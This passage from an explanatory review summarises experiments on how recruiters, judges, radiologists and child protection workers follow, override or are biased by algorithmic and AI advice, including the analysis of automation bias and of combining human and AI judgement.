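| Advice | AI, well-paid jobs | Participants, well-paid jobs | AI, badly paid jobs | Participants, badly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately for White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderately against them | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severely for White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
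| Severely against them | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

When the AI's advice was moderately biased, participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. When it was severely biased, their choices were slightly less biased than the AI's, but they still chose the favoured group 85 to 91 percent of the time. Choices made with severely biased advice all differed clearly from those made with no advice or neutral advice. The effect of moderately biased advice is less certain, because the differences in three of the eight comparisons with no advice or neutral advice could be due to chance.

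About half the participants later rated the advice as good, and those who thought it good or important tended to make more biased choices. But thinking the advice was poor did little to protect participants from its bias. When severely biased advice went against White candidates for well-paid jobs, even participants who called it poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour those candidates than when they had no advice.

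Participants who called the advice unimportant shifted by only about 4 points on average when severe advice matched the usual stereotype, with White people in the well-paid jobs and others in the badly paid ones. They shifted by 49 points when severe advice went against the stereotype. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people recognise bias more easily when it runs in the familiar direction. That is plausible, but each participant gave a single rating for all the advice, so nobody knows which scenario they had in mind, and the researchers treat this part of their analysis as exploratory.

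The experiment behind the 90 percent figure shows that most people will use biased advice to choose between equally good candidates. It did not test whether they would pass over a clearly better candidate because of a red cross. Participants had to drop one of four equally good candidates in a hurry, and under severe bias two of the four had red crosses. The instructions gave no reason to suspect bias, and without one, a tick is a sensible way to break a tie. The one clearly worse candidate never had a tick, so the advice never conflicted with an obvious difference in quality. Even so, real applicant pools contain many people who are hard to tell apart, and a bias that decides only the close cases can still shut out a lot of them.

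### Professionals who mostly ignored the advice

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran the second experiment in 2023. It asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants whose later performance the researchers already knew (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024).

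The applicants were 528 members of the public who had spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers and had decided how much of a small loan they would repay. Each professional then saw twelve pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair to hire or lend to. The screen showed only each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired had done more sums, and bankers earned more if their borrower had repaid more.

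About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third had a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI, which used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Both AIs gave each applicant a plus, minus or equals sign for every characteristic and then an overall grade.

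*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a longer report on the same experiment, states that the two applicants in a pair were never more than two grades apart. Even with a two-grade gap, the professionals chose the better-graded applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

They followed the fair AI no more than the generic one. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a short summary for the public, presents this as evidence that people follow an AI's advice whether or not it is fair. That could give the impression that the professionals obeyed both. In fact they largely disregarded both, and it cost them money, because most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the recommendation. (The AIs had an unusual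 advantage, having learned from the same applicants they were grading. In a real job, following every recommendation would be riskier.)

Yet the advice did change which candidates were successful. Without an AI, the professionals favoured women, although 51 percent had said beforehand that they preferred men. The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality.

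Advice that rarely changes people's minds can still reverse their overall preference if it consistently favours one side. Suppose recruiters choosing between a man and a woman pick the woman in 52 of 100 cases when deciding alone. If an aid that favours men changes five of those choices, they pick the woman in 47. Random errors would mostly cancel out, because some would favour men and others women, but these changes all favour men. An employer that sees its recruiters ignoring the aid most of the time might wrongly conclude that the aid's bias is harmless.

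Biased advice is not necessarily wrong. In the researchers' own checks, the generic AI was about 91 percent accurate, compared with about 85 percent for the fair one, so following its recommendations was beneficial even though they discriminated. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, the favoured candidates were no better than the others, so following the biased recommendations had no such benefit.

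### Comparing the two designs

If the advice had no influence, the main figure in both experiments would be roughly 50 percent. The difference between 90 and 55 percent is therefore large, and the designs differ in at least six ways that might explain it.

| | Wilson and colleagues | Gaudeul and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Members of an online panel, mostly with little or no hiring experience | Human resources and banking professionals |
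| Pay | Fixed, $8.65 | Depended on the chosen applicant's performance |
| Applicants | Four with matched qualifications, one unqualified | Differed in education, income, age and interview score |
| Time | Four minutes for five résumés | No stated limit per pair; the researchers removed people who finished unusually fast or slowly |
| Warning about bias | None | Explicit for the generic AI |
| Form of the advice | Tick or cross | A sign for each characteristic and an overall grade |

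The matched qualifications seem the most likely explanation. Wilson and colleagues removed almost every other reason for preferring one candidate, so participants had little besides the tick to base a choice on. The European professionals could see that one applicant had interviewed better or had more education, and many had firm views about which characteristics mattered. They had ranked those characteristics a few minutes earlier and then seen their ranking on the screen, so they had more reason to resist a grade that contradicted it.

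The form of the advice may also matter. A list of signs shows readers where the AI's priorities differ from their own, while a tick gives them no reasons to dispute. The Joint Research Centre interviewed 13 of its participants afterwards, and they doubted that an AI could rate things such as an interview. They might have accepted the same recommendation if it had been shown as a plain tick. Neither experiment varied the form of the advice or let participants question the AI about its reasons, as a recruiter can now do with a chatbot.

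The warning about bias cannot explain much of the gap, because the professionals with the fair AI had no such warning and followed their AI just as little. More surprisingly, the warning made little difference to the generic AI's users. In the interviews, participants said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, which may be one reason. Gaudeul and colleagues also cite Ghasemaghaei and Kordzadeh (2024), who found that people do not necessarily feel guilty about following a biased algorithm and suggest that this is because they shift responsibility to the system.

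People may react differently when they discover the bias themselves. Wilson and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), with 260 participants and an AI that favoured either German or Turkish candidates. Participants who noticed the bias relied on the AI less. But they may already have been more sceptical, so this result does not show that pointing out a bias would have the same effect.

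Payment by results may have made the European professionals think harder and trust their own conclusions, even though following the AI was profitable. The difference in time pressure could have had the expected effect, with hurried people relying more on the tick, but nobody has run Wilson and colleagues' task both with and without the four-minute limit.

The remaining difference is professional experience. Wilson and colleagues found that hiring experience did not help predict how participants responded to the AI, but few of them worked as recruiters. An experiment with 181 professional recruiters is a better test of whether experience matters.

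### When checking does not seem worth the effort

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired these recruiters through an online freelance platform at their usual rates, about $40 an hour on average. Each recruiter assessed 44 job applications and decided which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview for a software job. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that had tested people's mathematics, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

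Some recruiters worked alone. The others had an AI that was right about 75 percent of the time, about 85 percent of the time or almost always, and were told how accurate it was. They practised on twelve applications, learning after each whether they had been right, and then assessed 32 more without feedback. In the table, the figure for each AI is the average for recruiters working alone plus the estimated effect of that AI.

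| | No AI | 75 percent AI | 85 percent AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that matched the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds spent per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |

Dell'Acqua's recruiters were professionals with money at stake, like those in the European experiment, but they followed the AI more often when it was better. So neither professional experience nor performance pay is enough to make people disregard an aid. Dell'Acqua's recruiters knew how accurate their AI was and had tried it out with feedback, whereas the professionals the Joint Research Centre interviewed complained that they had no feedback on whether they or the AI had been right. This may be one of the most important differences, though no experiment here tests its effect separately.

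Recruiters contradicted the near-perfect AI about 15 percent of the time, even though the instructions said it was right in more than 99 percent of cases.

The title refers to drivers who stop watching the road because the car drives itself well. In Dell'Acqua's model, a recruiter can accept the AI's recommendation or check the application thoroughly, which takes effort but reveals the right answer. Suppose she finds checking worth the effort only when the recommendation has more than a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If the AI is right 75 percent of the time, she checks, and the final decision is correct. If the AI is right 85 percent of the time, she accepts its recommendations, and 15 percent of the decisions are wrong. Her choice is sensible from her own point of view, but the employer gets worse decisions with the more accurate AI.

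Dell'Acqua acknowledges that in reality checking does not always reveal the truth, but the time recruiters spent fits the model. Compared with recruiters working alone, those with the weaker AI spent 50% more time on each application, and those with the better AI spent about the same. The other measure of effort, the number of times recruiters clicked to open parts of an application, did not differ clearly between the groups.

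Dell'Acqua concludes that the recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the weaker one, but the evidence is thin. The difference in correct decisions is one percentage point and could easily be due to chance. The difference is larger on a second measure, which also gives credit for being confident when right, but its statistical significance is borderline.

The averages do contain stronger evidence of reduced checking. Let *x* be the share of all decisions in which a recruiter followed wrong advice. Recruiters are right when they follow correct advice or reject wrong advice, so

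correct decisions = (decisions matching the AI − *x*) + (share of advice that is wrong − *x*)

For the 85 percent AI, this gives 74 = (74 − *x*) + (15 − *x*), so *x* is 7.5. Recruiters accepted about half of the AI's 15 mistakes per 100 applications. For the 75 percent AI, 75 = (53 − *x*) + (25 − *x*), so *x* is 1.5, and recruiters accepted only about 6 percent of its mistakes. The calculation is rough because it uses rounded figures and adjusted averages, but the difference is too big for rounding to explain.

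So recruiters with the better AI let far more of its errors through. But those with the weaker AI, who were more vigilant, also rejected more of its correct recommendations. By the same calculation, they rejected nearly a third, compared with about a fifth for those with the better AI. The two effects roughly cancelled out.

Dell'Acqua suggests that firms may get more out of people by giving them a less accurate AI. In this task, it would have been simpler to let the AI decide alone. By his figures, the AI that was 85 percent accurate would have outperformed the recruiters who used it by about ten percentage points. The recruiters accepted half of its mistakes, but they made more errors by overruling it when it was right.

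### Starting from the aid's answer

Reduced effort explains why people fail to look for mistakes, but *anchoring*, which means starting from an existing number or answer and adjusting it too little, could mislead even those who do look. A recruiter who sees a red cross before she reads a résumé may assume the candidate should be rejected as she reads, and notice the gap in employment before the good references.

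Anchoring would explain why Wilson and colleagues' participants followed advice that they later called poor. Tie-breaking would also explain it, since even poor advice may seem better than none when four candidates look the same.

*Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, by Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022), offers a way to tell whether people follow advice merely because it is there. Online workers read eight short biographies and had to pick the four that belonged to people in a given occupation. For example, they had to pick out four surgeons when the other four were physicians. Some workers saw recommendations from a neural network, some from a simpler model that looks only at which words appear, and some from a coin flip. The screen looked the same in every case and gave no reasons for the recommendations. The results below are averaged over the six occupations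 in the study.

| Source of advice | Advice alone: correct picks | Worker with the advice: correct picks |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58% |
| Coin flip | 50% | 57% |
| Neural network | 85% | 66% |
| Word-based model | 83% | 72% |

If workers had copied whatever the screen showed, coin-flip recommendations would have made them less accurate, but their accuracy hardly fell. This is a weak test, because workers on their own were not much better than chance. Letting the coin decide a fifth of their picks would lower their accuracy only from about 58 percent to 56.

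The two accurate models were about equally good, and workers could not see which one they were using, but they gained about 14 points from the word-based model and only 8 from the neural network. Something in the recommendations themselves must have made the word-based model's advice easier to accept. Perhaps it picked biographies containing the terms that a human reader also looks for, so its choices seemed right. If so, workers were comparing the advice with their own reading of the text rather than being anchored by it.

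Peng and colleagues also found that some models reduced gender bias in the final decisions while others increased it. When workers followed an accurate model less often, their decisions were less accurate but also less biased. An employer therefore cannot predict the bias of the final decisions from the model's bias alone.

A proper test of anchoring would show the advice to some recruiters before they form a view and to others afterwards. None of these four hiring experiments did that. In Schemmer and colleagues' study of fake hotel reviews, participants answered first and then switched to the algorithm's answer in only about 30 percent of disagreements, perhaps because they were anchored to their own answers. But the hotel task differs from Wilson and colleagues' experiment in so many other ways that comparing the two gives only weak evidence about anchoring.

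### Advice that fits what people already believe

Selective adherence predicts that people will follow advice more readily when it matches what they already believe. A recruiter who thinks that older workers learn slowly would accept a low score for an older applicant and question a high one. Human review would then remove advice the recruiter disagrees with and leave in place the aid's mistakes that fit the recruiter's beliefs.

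Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested whether people in the Netherlands follow algorithms more than human experts. In their first experiment, 605 people received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with information that gave them reason to doubt it. They followed the algorithm no more than the expert. The second experiment, with 904 people, found the same, and also varied whether the advice matched a stereotype about the person's group. Participants followed advice from either source more when it matched the stereotype. People can therefore be selective about advice of any kind, and the problem may have little to do with software.

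The third experiment repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants. As before, participants did not favour the algorithm over the expert, but this time they showed no selective adherence. The study took place shortly after a national scandal in which the Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to check claims for childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That may be right, but civil servants might also differ from the public in other ways, or the earlier result might have been due to chance. One positive result and one failed replication are not enough to treat selective adherence as a general rule.

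Evidence is also divided on whether people follow advice because it matches what they already believe. Gaudeul and colleagues cite a study by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) in which police officers followed an AI's advice when it matched their professional intuition. Wilson and colleagues' participants followed severely biased advice about as readily when it went against the racial stereotype as when it fitted it. Participants' own beliefs about race and status, measured with a questionnaire and a test of implicit associations, did not help to predict their decisions.

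Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. But their data fit a simpler explanation than selective adherence, in which recruiters just add the advice to their own preferences. Suppose one recruiter, deciding alone, would pick the man in 60 of 100 pairs and another would pick him in 40. If an aid that always recommends the man leads each to pick him five more times, the first agrees with it 65 times and the second 45. The first seems to trust the aid more, although it influenced both equally. In the experiment, professionals' stated preferences affected their choices by the same amount with and without an AI, as one would expect under this explanation.

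The experiment found no sign that either AI made the professionals' own prejudices count for more. This matters for fair aids too, because an unbiased aid could in theory help a biased recruiter to discriminate more precisely. In Gaudeul and colleagues' example, a recruiter hires a man unless the woman is at least two points better. The woman would produce work of quality 7 and the man work of quality 6. With an accurate aid, the recruiter sees the one-point difference and hires the man. Without it, he might misjudge them as 8 and 5 and hire the woman. Misjudgement could equally harm a woman who really was three points better, so the overall effect depends on the applicants.

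### Does experience with AI help?

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, found that people with a little experience of AI were the most prone to automation bias. The study asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, and automation bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introduction to AI might therefore make a sceptical recruiter too trusting. But the study compared people who already differed in experience, and they surely differed in other ways too. The task also came from national security, where most participants had no skills of their own to rely on.

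The effect of experience was less clear in the hiring experiments. Wilson and colleagues' participants did not detectably differ in their choices according to how much they had read or heard about AI in hiring. Among Dell'Acqua's recruiters, those who had used AI advice in recruiting before spent about 16 extra seconds per application when they had the weaker AI, compared with 7 for the others. The weaker AI also improved their accuracy more, by about 5 percentage points compared with 2 for the others.

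The result was reversed with the near-perfect AI, which raised accuracy by about 8 points for recruiters with AI experience and about 14 for the others, because the experienced ones overruled it more. Recruiters with long experience of hiring showed a similar pattern. These groups were small, so the differences between them are uncertain, but they suggest that experience made recruiters more willing to override the AI in general, even when it was almost never wrong.

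## Do judges, doctors and caseworkers use algorithmic advice well?

Like the experienced recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment, judges, doctors and child protection workers have their own expertise, and often have information about a case that the algorithm lacks. But most of the bail judges in a large American study made worse decisions than the algorithm they overrode. Radiologists gained nothing on average from an AI that was more accurate than most of them. Child protection teams did much better with their tool, although they did not follow its scores closely.

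### Bail judges

A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city who handled 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain. By law, the judges may consider only those two risks, so the standard for a good decision is unusually clear.

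The judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain, or 18 percent of all recommendations.

Differences in release rates make it harder to tell whether these overrides helped. A judge who releases 95 percent of defendants will normally see a larger share of those released get into trouble than one who releases 75 percent, even if both are equally good at spotting risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80 of 100 defendants, they ask what would have happened if the 80 with the lowest scores had been released instead. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does gets the same result, however many she releases. She does better than the algorithm only if she is better at telling who is risky.

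The comparison runs into the same gap as in hiring. Some of those 80 low scorers are people the judge detained, and nobody can observe whether they would have missed court. But the court's shift system assigns defendants to judges more or less at random, so all the judges see similar people. Angelova and colleagues use this to estimate the missing outcomes:

1. They take all defendants whose scores fall below a certain cut-off.
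2. For each judge, they plot the share of these defendants she released against the share of those released who missed court or were arrested again.
3. They draw a line through the 62 points and extend it to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. The line's value there is an estimate of the misconduct rate for the whole group, including the people real judges detained.
4. They repeat this for other cut-offs, until they have a figure for the algorithm at every judge's release rate.

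By this method, the algorithm would release just over 80 percent of defendants, and about 13.8 percent of those released would commit misconduct. If the judges had released everyone, 14.7 percent would have done so. The judges actually released 83 percent of defendants, and 15.9 percent of those committed misconduct. If the algorithm had chosen whom to release at the judges' own release rates, the misconduct rate among released defendants would have been 2.4 percentage points lower on average.

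Angelova and colleagues point out that releasing every defendant would lower the city's misconduct rate among people released. But the number of people who commit misconduct would rise, from about 13 in every 100 defendants (15.9 percent of the 83 released now) to between 14 and 15.

An estimated 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69 percent did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random. The 69 percent estimate is uncertain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points, but the 90 percent estimate hardly changes when the researchers count only violent arrests, weight each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, or rely less on extrapolation. The differences between judges were not just luck, since a judge who did one point worse than the algorithm in the first half of her cases did about 0.7 points worse, on average, in the second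 half.

### What the better judges did differently

The remaining 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm, and they overrode it about as often as their colleagues. A chief judge in this city could not have identified them by counting overrides, whereas in the hiring study by Hoffman and colleagues, frequent exceptions were a warning sign. Years of experience would have helped very little. The only personal characteristic that clearly predicted performance was a past career in the police. Former officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

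Both groups also used the algorithm's inputs, such as earlier arrests, in much the same way. The difference in their performance came from how they used other information. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted the judges' decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone, and estimated how well each group would have done by following it. The better judges outperformed the model of their decisions, so their extra information was helping, while the weaker judges did worse than the model of theirs.

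The weaker judges were less likely than the better ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicts misconduct well. They were more likely to release people with aggravating factors on file, such as a threat to a victim, which do predict misconduct. In a survey, they attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges cared more about mental health, drug use and money problems.

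Weaker judges also overreacted to dramatic cases. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while out on bail, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, even though that case was almost no evidence about the later, unrelated defendants. The better judges' rate did not noticeably change.

Prediction may not explain all of the better judges' success. They were more likely to order drug or alcohol treatment and supervision before trial, and less likely to require money bail. If treatment and supervision prevented some misconduct, the comparison overstates how well these judges predicted it. The group is also mixed, because it includes every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90 percent.

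### Sentencing in Virginia

A sentencing judge may legitimately care about more than the risk of another crime, which makes her overrides harder to evaluate. In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies and sex offences. The guidelines recommended "diversion", a sentence without jail or prison, for nonviolent offenders with low scores. For sex offenders with high scores, they raised the upper end of the recommended sentence. Judges could ignore both recommendations.

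Algorithmic recommendations have changed both sentencing and bail decisions. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders just on either side of a cut-off, who differed in little except the recommendation. Nonviolent offenders who barely qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who barely missed it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Sex offenders just above their cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to be locked up than those just below it, and their sentences were 34 percent longer. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more common in borderline bail cases.

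Virginia's judges still diverted fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders for whom the guidelines recommended it. Total incarceration for nonviolent offenders did not change relative to offenders the reform did not cover, but low scorers spent less time locked up and high scorers spent more. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the scores had helped judges lock up the right people. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

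Age explains much of this. Young people reoffend more often, so they get high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young offenders less to blame. The scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and would have raised it by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Young defendants' sentences became 12 percent longer relative to older defendants' sentences, compared with 53 percent if judges had fully complied.

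If the only goal is to prevent reoffending, these are bad overrides, because they release the people most likely to offend again. A judge who thinks a 19-year-old deserves a second chance would call them correct. In the version published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac estimate that strict adherence to the algorithm would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young people. Data on reoffending can't show whether that is a good trade-off.

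Some of the judges' discretion is harder to defend, because they were more likely to be lenient with a high-scoring white defendant than with a black defendant who had the same score. The researchers detected no change in racial disparities statewide, but disparities grew in the courts where the scores had the most influence.

Even if judges had always followed the algorithm, they might have achieved little, because future crime is hard to predict. Stevenson and Doleac built their own prediction tool, and under ideal conditions it explained less than 3 percent of the variation in reoffending.

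Bail judges, too, may sometimes override the algorithm to pursue aims other than the one the law gives them, but mistakes seem to explain most of the damage. If judges were being lenient with young defendants, for example, they should have done better with older ones. Angelova and colleagues repeated their analysis by age, race, education and seriousness of the charge, and at least 74 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group. The judges who predicted best also tended to have smaller racial disparities.

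### Radiologists and the second opinion

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how people combine an algorithm's advice with their own judgement, a question the court studies could not answer. They asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford's hospitals. Every radiologist read some X-rays with no other information, some with an AI's estimate of the probability of each condition, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both.

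The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and was given only the image. The patient's history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. These can matter a great deal, because a cloudy patch on an X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. Pus from pneumonia is likely if the patient has had a persistent cough, and cancer becomes more likely if not.

Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists for probability estimates and counted a condition as present if the average was above 50 percent. Accuracy in this experiment therefore means agreement with those specialists. There is no override rate because the AI gave probabilities instead of verdicts.

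The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see the AI's estimates, their own estimates moved about 18 percent closer to the AI's, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4 percent but did not make them noticeably better at using the AI.

Average accuracy changed little because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Radiologists who saw the AI's estimate became more accurate when it gave a condition a very low probability, but less accurate when it gave an intermediate one. The loss of accuracy is odd, because someone who reasons correctly should never do worse, on average, with more information.

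Agarwal and colleagues explain it with two errors. They describe a radiologist's final estimate in terms of odds, meaning the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

log(final odds) = *b* × AI evidence + *d* × log(own odds)

The AI evidence is the logarithm of how many times more likely the AI's output is for a patient with the condition than for one without it. For an ideal reasoner, *b* and *d* would both equal 1. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists' *b* was about 0.26 and their *d* about 0.88, so they gave the AI far too little weight.

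Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20 percent chance of having pneumonia, or odds of one to four. The AI then gives an output that is four times as common among patients with pneumonia as among those without. If this is new evidence, the odds should rise to one to one, or 50 percent. A radiologist with the estimated weights would raise the probability only to about 30 percent. Giving the AI's output too little weight is a form of algorithm aversion, although few participants said they thought the AI was inaccurate.

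Giving the AI too little weight cannot by itself explain why its advice did harm. A radiologist who does this still adjusts her assessment in the right direction, but by too little, so she is better off than without the AI.

The harm comes from radiologists treating the AI as an independent second opinion when both have looked at the same image. Suppose a condition affects 10 percent of patients and the AI puts the chance at 30 percent. Someone who knew nothing else should become more worried. But a radiologist who has already noticed a suspicious shadow and put the chance at 50 percent might have expected a higher figure from the AI if the patient were ill. For her, 30 percent could be reassuring. If she treats the AI's estimate as independent, she counts it as further evidence of disease and raises her own estimate when she should lower it.

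Of the models Agarwal and colleagues compared, only the one with both errors reproduced the harm done by middling AI estimates. They did not preregister this part of the analysis. The model also describes an average radiologist, but individuals varied widely, and 48 percent did better with the AI than without it.

The AI was an academic image classifier from 2019. Newer tools may be more accurate, but the overlap would remain as long as the AI and the radiologist rely mainly on the same image. The radiologists also knew that their answers could not affect the patients, whose cases were in the past. They were still about as accurate as the original hospital reports on the same patients, which suggests that they took the work seriously.

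### Child protection workers

When someone in the United States reports possible child abuse or neglect, social workers must decide, often within minutes, whether to investigate the family. Some agencies give them a risk score calculated from the family's records.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault made the tool display wrong scores for some families, creating a natural test of whether workers notice an aid's mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that workers were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong. The fault affected inputs about a family's earlier contact with the agency, and workers could look up the correct history, according to a summary of the study in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*. However, workers showed a slight tendency to follow the tool when dropping a case required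 a supervisor's approval.

The Allegheny study is good evidence that people can spot an algorithm's mistake when they have access to the underlying facts, but it does not show whether the children were safer as a result. Radiologists can't catch an AI's errors this way, because they can't look up the right answer in another database.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025; figures from the February 2026 version) tested how well caseworkers use algorithmic advice, in a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681 at a child protection agency. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports, and sent an investigator to about 30 percent of the families. For a random selection of families, the team could choose to consult a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of entering foster care within two years. Teams consulted the score in at least 73 percent of decisions.

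Children in the group with the tool had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the control group. A broader index of harm, based on hospital records, also improved. The teams achieved this without investigating more families overall. They investigated more of the children who later proved to be at risk of harm and fewer of those in better health.

Surprisingly, the teams did not investigate more children with high scores. Grimon and Mills suggest that a high score is not always a good reason to investigate. A family with a long record may be at high risk but already known to the agency, so another visit would change little. A recent change at home, such as a new adult moving in, could make a visit valuable even if the score is moderate.

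The teams' notes fit this explanation. When teams had the tool, they discussed family structure and changes in circumstances more, apparently because the score had already summarized the family's history. The benefits were concentrated in complex cases, including those where the workers had expressed doubt.

The tool also affected which children the teams investigated needlessly. Without it, they investigated Black children far more often than other children with similar risk factors, but when they used it, they investigated low-scoring Black children at about the same rate as other low-scoring children. The researchers did not detect an increase in harm. Only 4 percent of the sample was Black, so this result is less certain than the one about injuries.

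Grimon and Mills also conclude that the teams with the tool did better than the algorithm would have done alone. This conclusion rests on simulations, because it would have been unlawful to let the algorithm make the decisions for any group in the trial. The evidence that the tool helped the workers is much stronger, but it comes from a single county, and the trial belongs to a research programme co-led by the tool's developer. The pandemic disrupted an evaluation of a similar tool elsewhere so much that it could not measure the effect on children.

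### What goes with good overrides?

People seem to need extra information to override an algorithm well, but having it is clearly not enough. All the bail judges had access to facts that the algorithm did not use, and most of the judges made worse decisions because of them. The better judges concentrated on facts with a plausible connection to the outcome, such as addiction. The child protection teams could compare a family's past with what the caller had just reported.

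It also seems to help if the person and the aid do different parts of the job. The child protection score summarised old records, so the team could focus on the present. In the X-ray experiment, the AI did the same task as the radiologist, who had to work out how much of its opinion was already reflected in her own.

A heavy workload does not seem to fully explain poor overrides. It fits the bail judges, who usually made up their minds from the written report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. But the radiologists spent about 2.8 minutes on each patient without any time limit, and the child protection teams also had only minutes per family. Those teams, however, had several people, with one looking up records while another took notes. The tool reduced disparities between groups of children more in larger teams, although the agency did not assign workers to teams at random.

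There is less evidence on feedback. When a released defendant is arrested again, the new case usually goes to a different judge, so bail judges mostly see the consequences of other judges' decisions. This may be why weaker judges reacted so strongly to a shocking case and why experience did not make judges better. But none of these studies compared professionals who learned how their decisions turned out with those who did not.

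### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments on many kinds of task. They compared people working with AI against either people or AI alone, whichever did better. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). It did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

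This is a demanding comparison because an employer may not know in advance whether its staff or the AI will do better. When the two are close, whichever scored higher in an experiment may also have done so partly by luck. The combination of people and AI outperformed people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations.

An update in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only experiments with generative AI, from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the minority of comparisons that also tested AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. The problem therefore persists with generative AI, at least in published experiments, many of which probably used models that companies have since replaced.

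In the update, AI improved people's performance most where it was stronger than they were. This is consistent with the earlier finding of losses in the same situation, because the update compares people using AI with people working alone, while the earlier finding compares them with the AI alone. Suppose a doctor gets 60 of 100 cases right, an AI gets 80, and the doctor with the AI gets 72. The doctor gets 12 more cases right than without the AI, but 8 fewer than the AI would alone. If the doctor gets 80 right, the AI 60 and the two together 83, the AI adds only 3 correct cases, but the combination does better than either alone.

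AI agents did nearly all the work of the update, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check, so some errors probably remain. The results also vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. The update excludes simple predictive models, so it would not have covered the risk scores used by the judges and child protection workers.

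Its most useful finding for those professions is that combinations in which people and AI handled different parts of a task did better, compared both with people alone and with whichever of people or AI performed better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these experiments may differ from the others in further ways, so the finding needs more research. It matches the contrast between the child protection teams and the radiologists.

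Some cases can also go to an algorithm and others to a person. Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should read each X-ray, given how radiologists behaved and what their time costs. For most patients, the best choice was either the AI alone or a radiologist who never saw the AI's estimate. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's estimate with their own reading, a radiologist with AI help would be the best choice for many more patients.

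## Why do people reject an algorithm that does better than they do?

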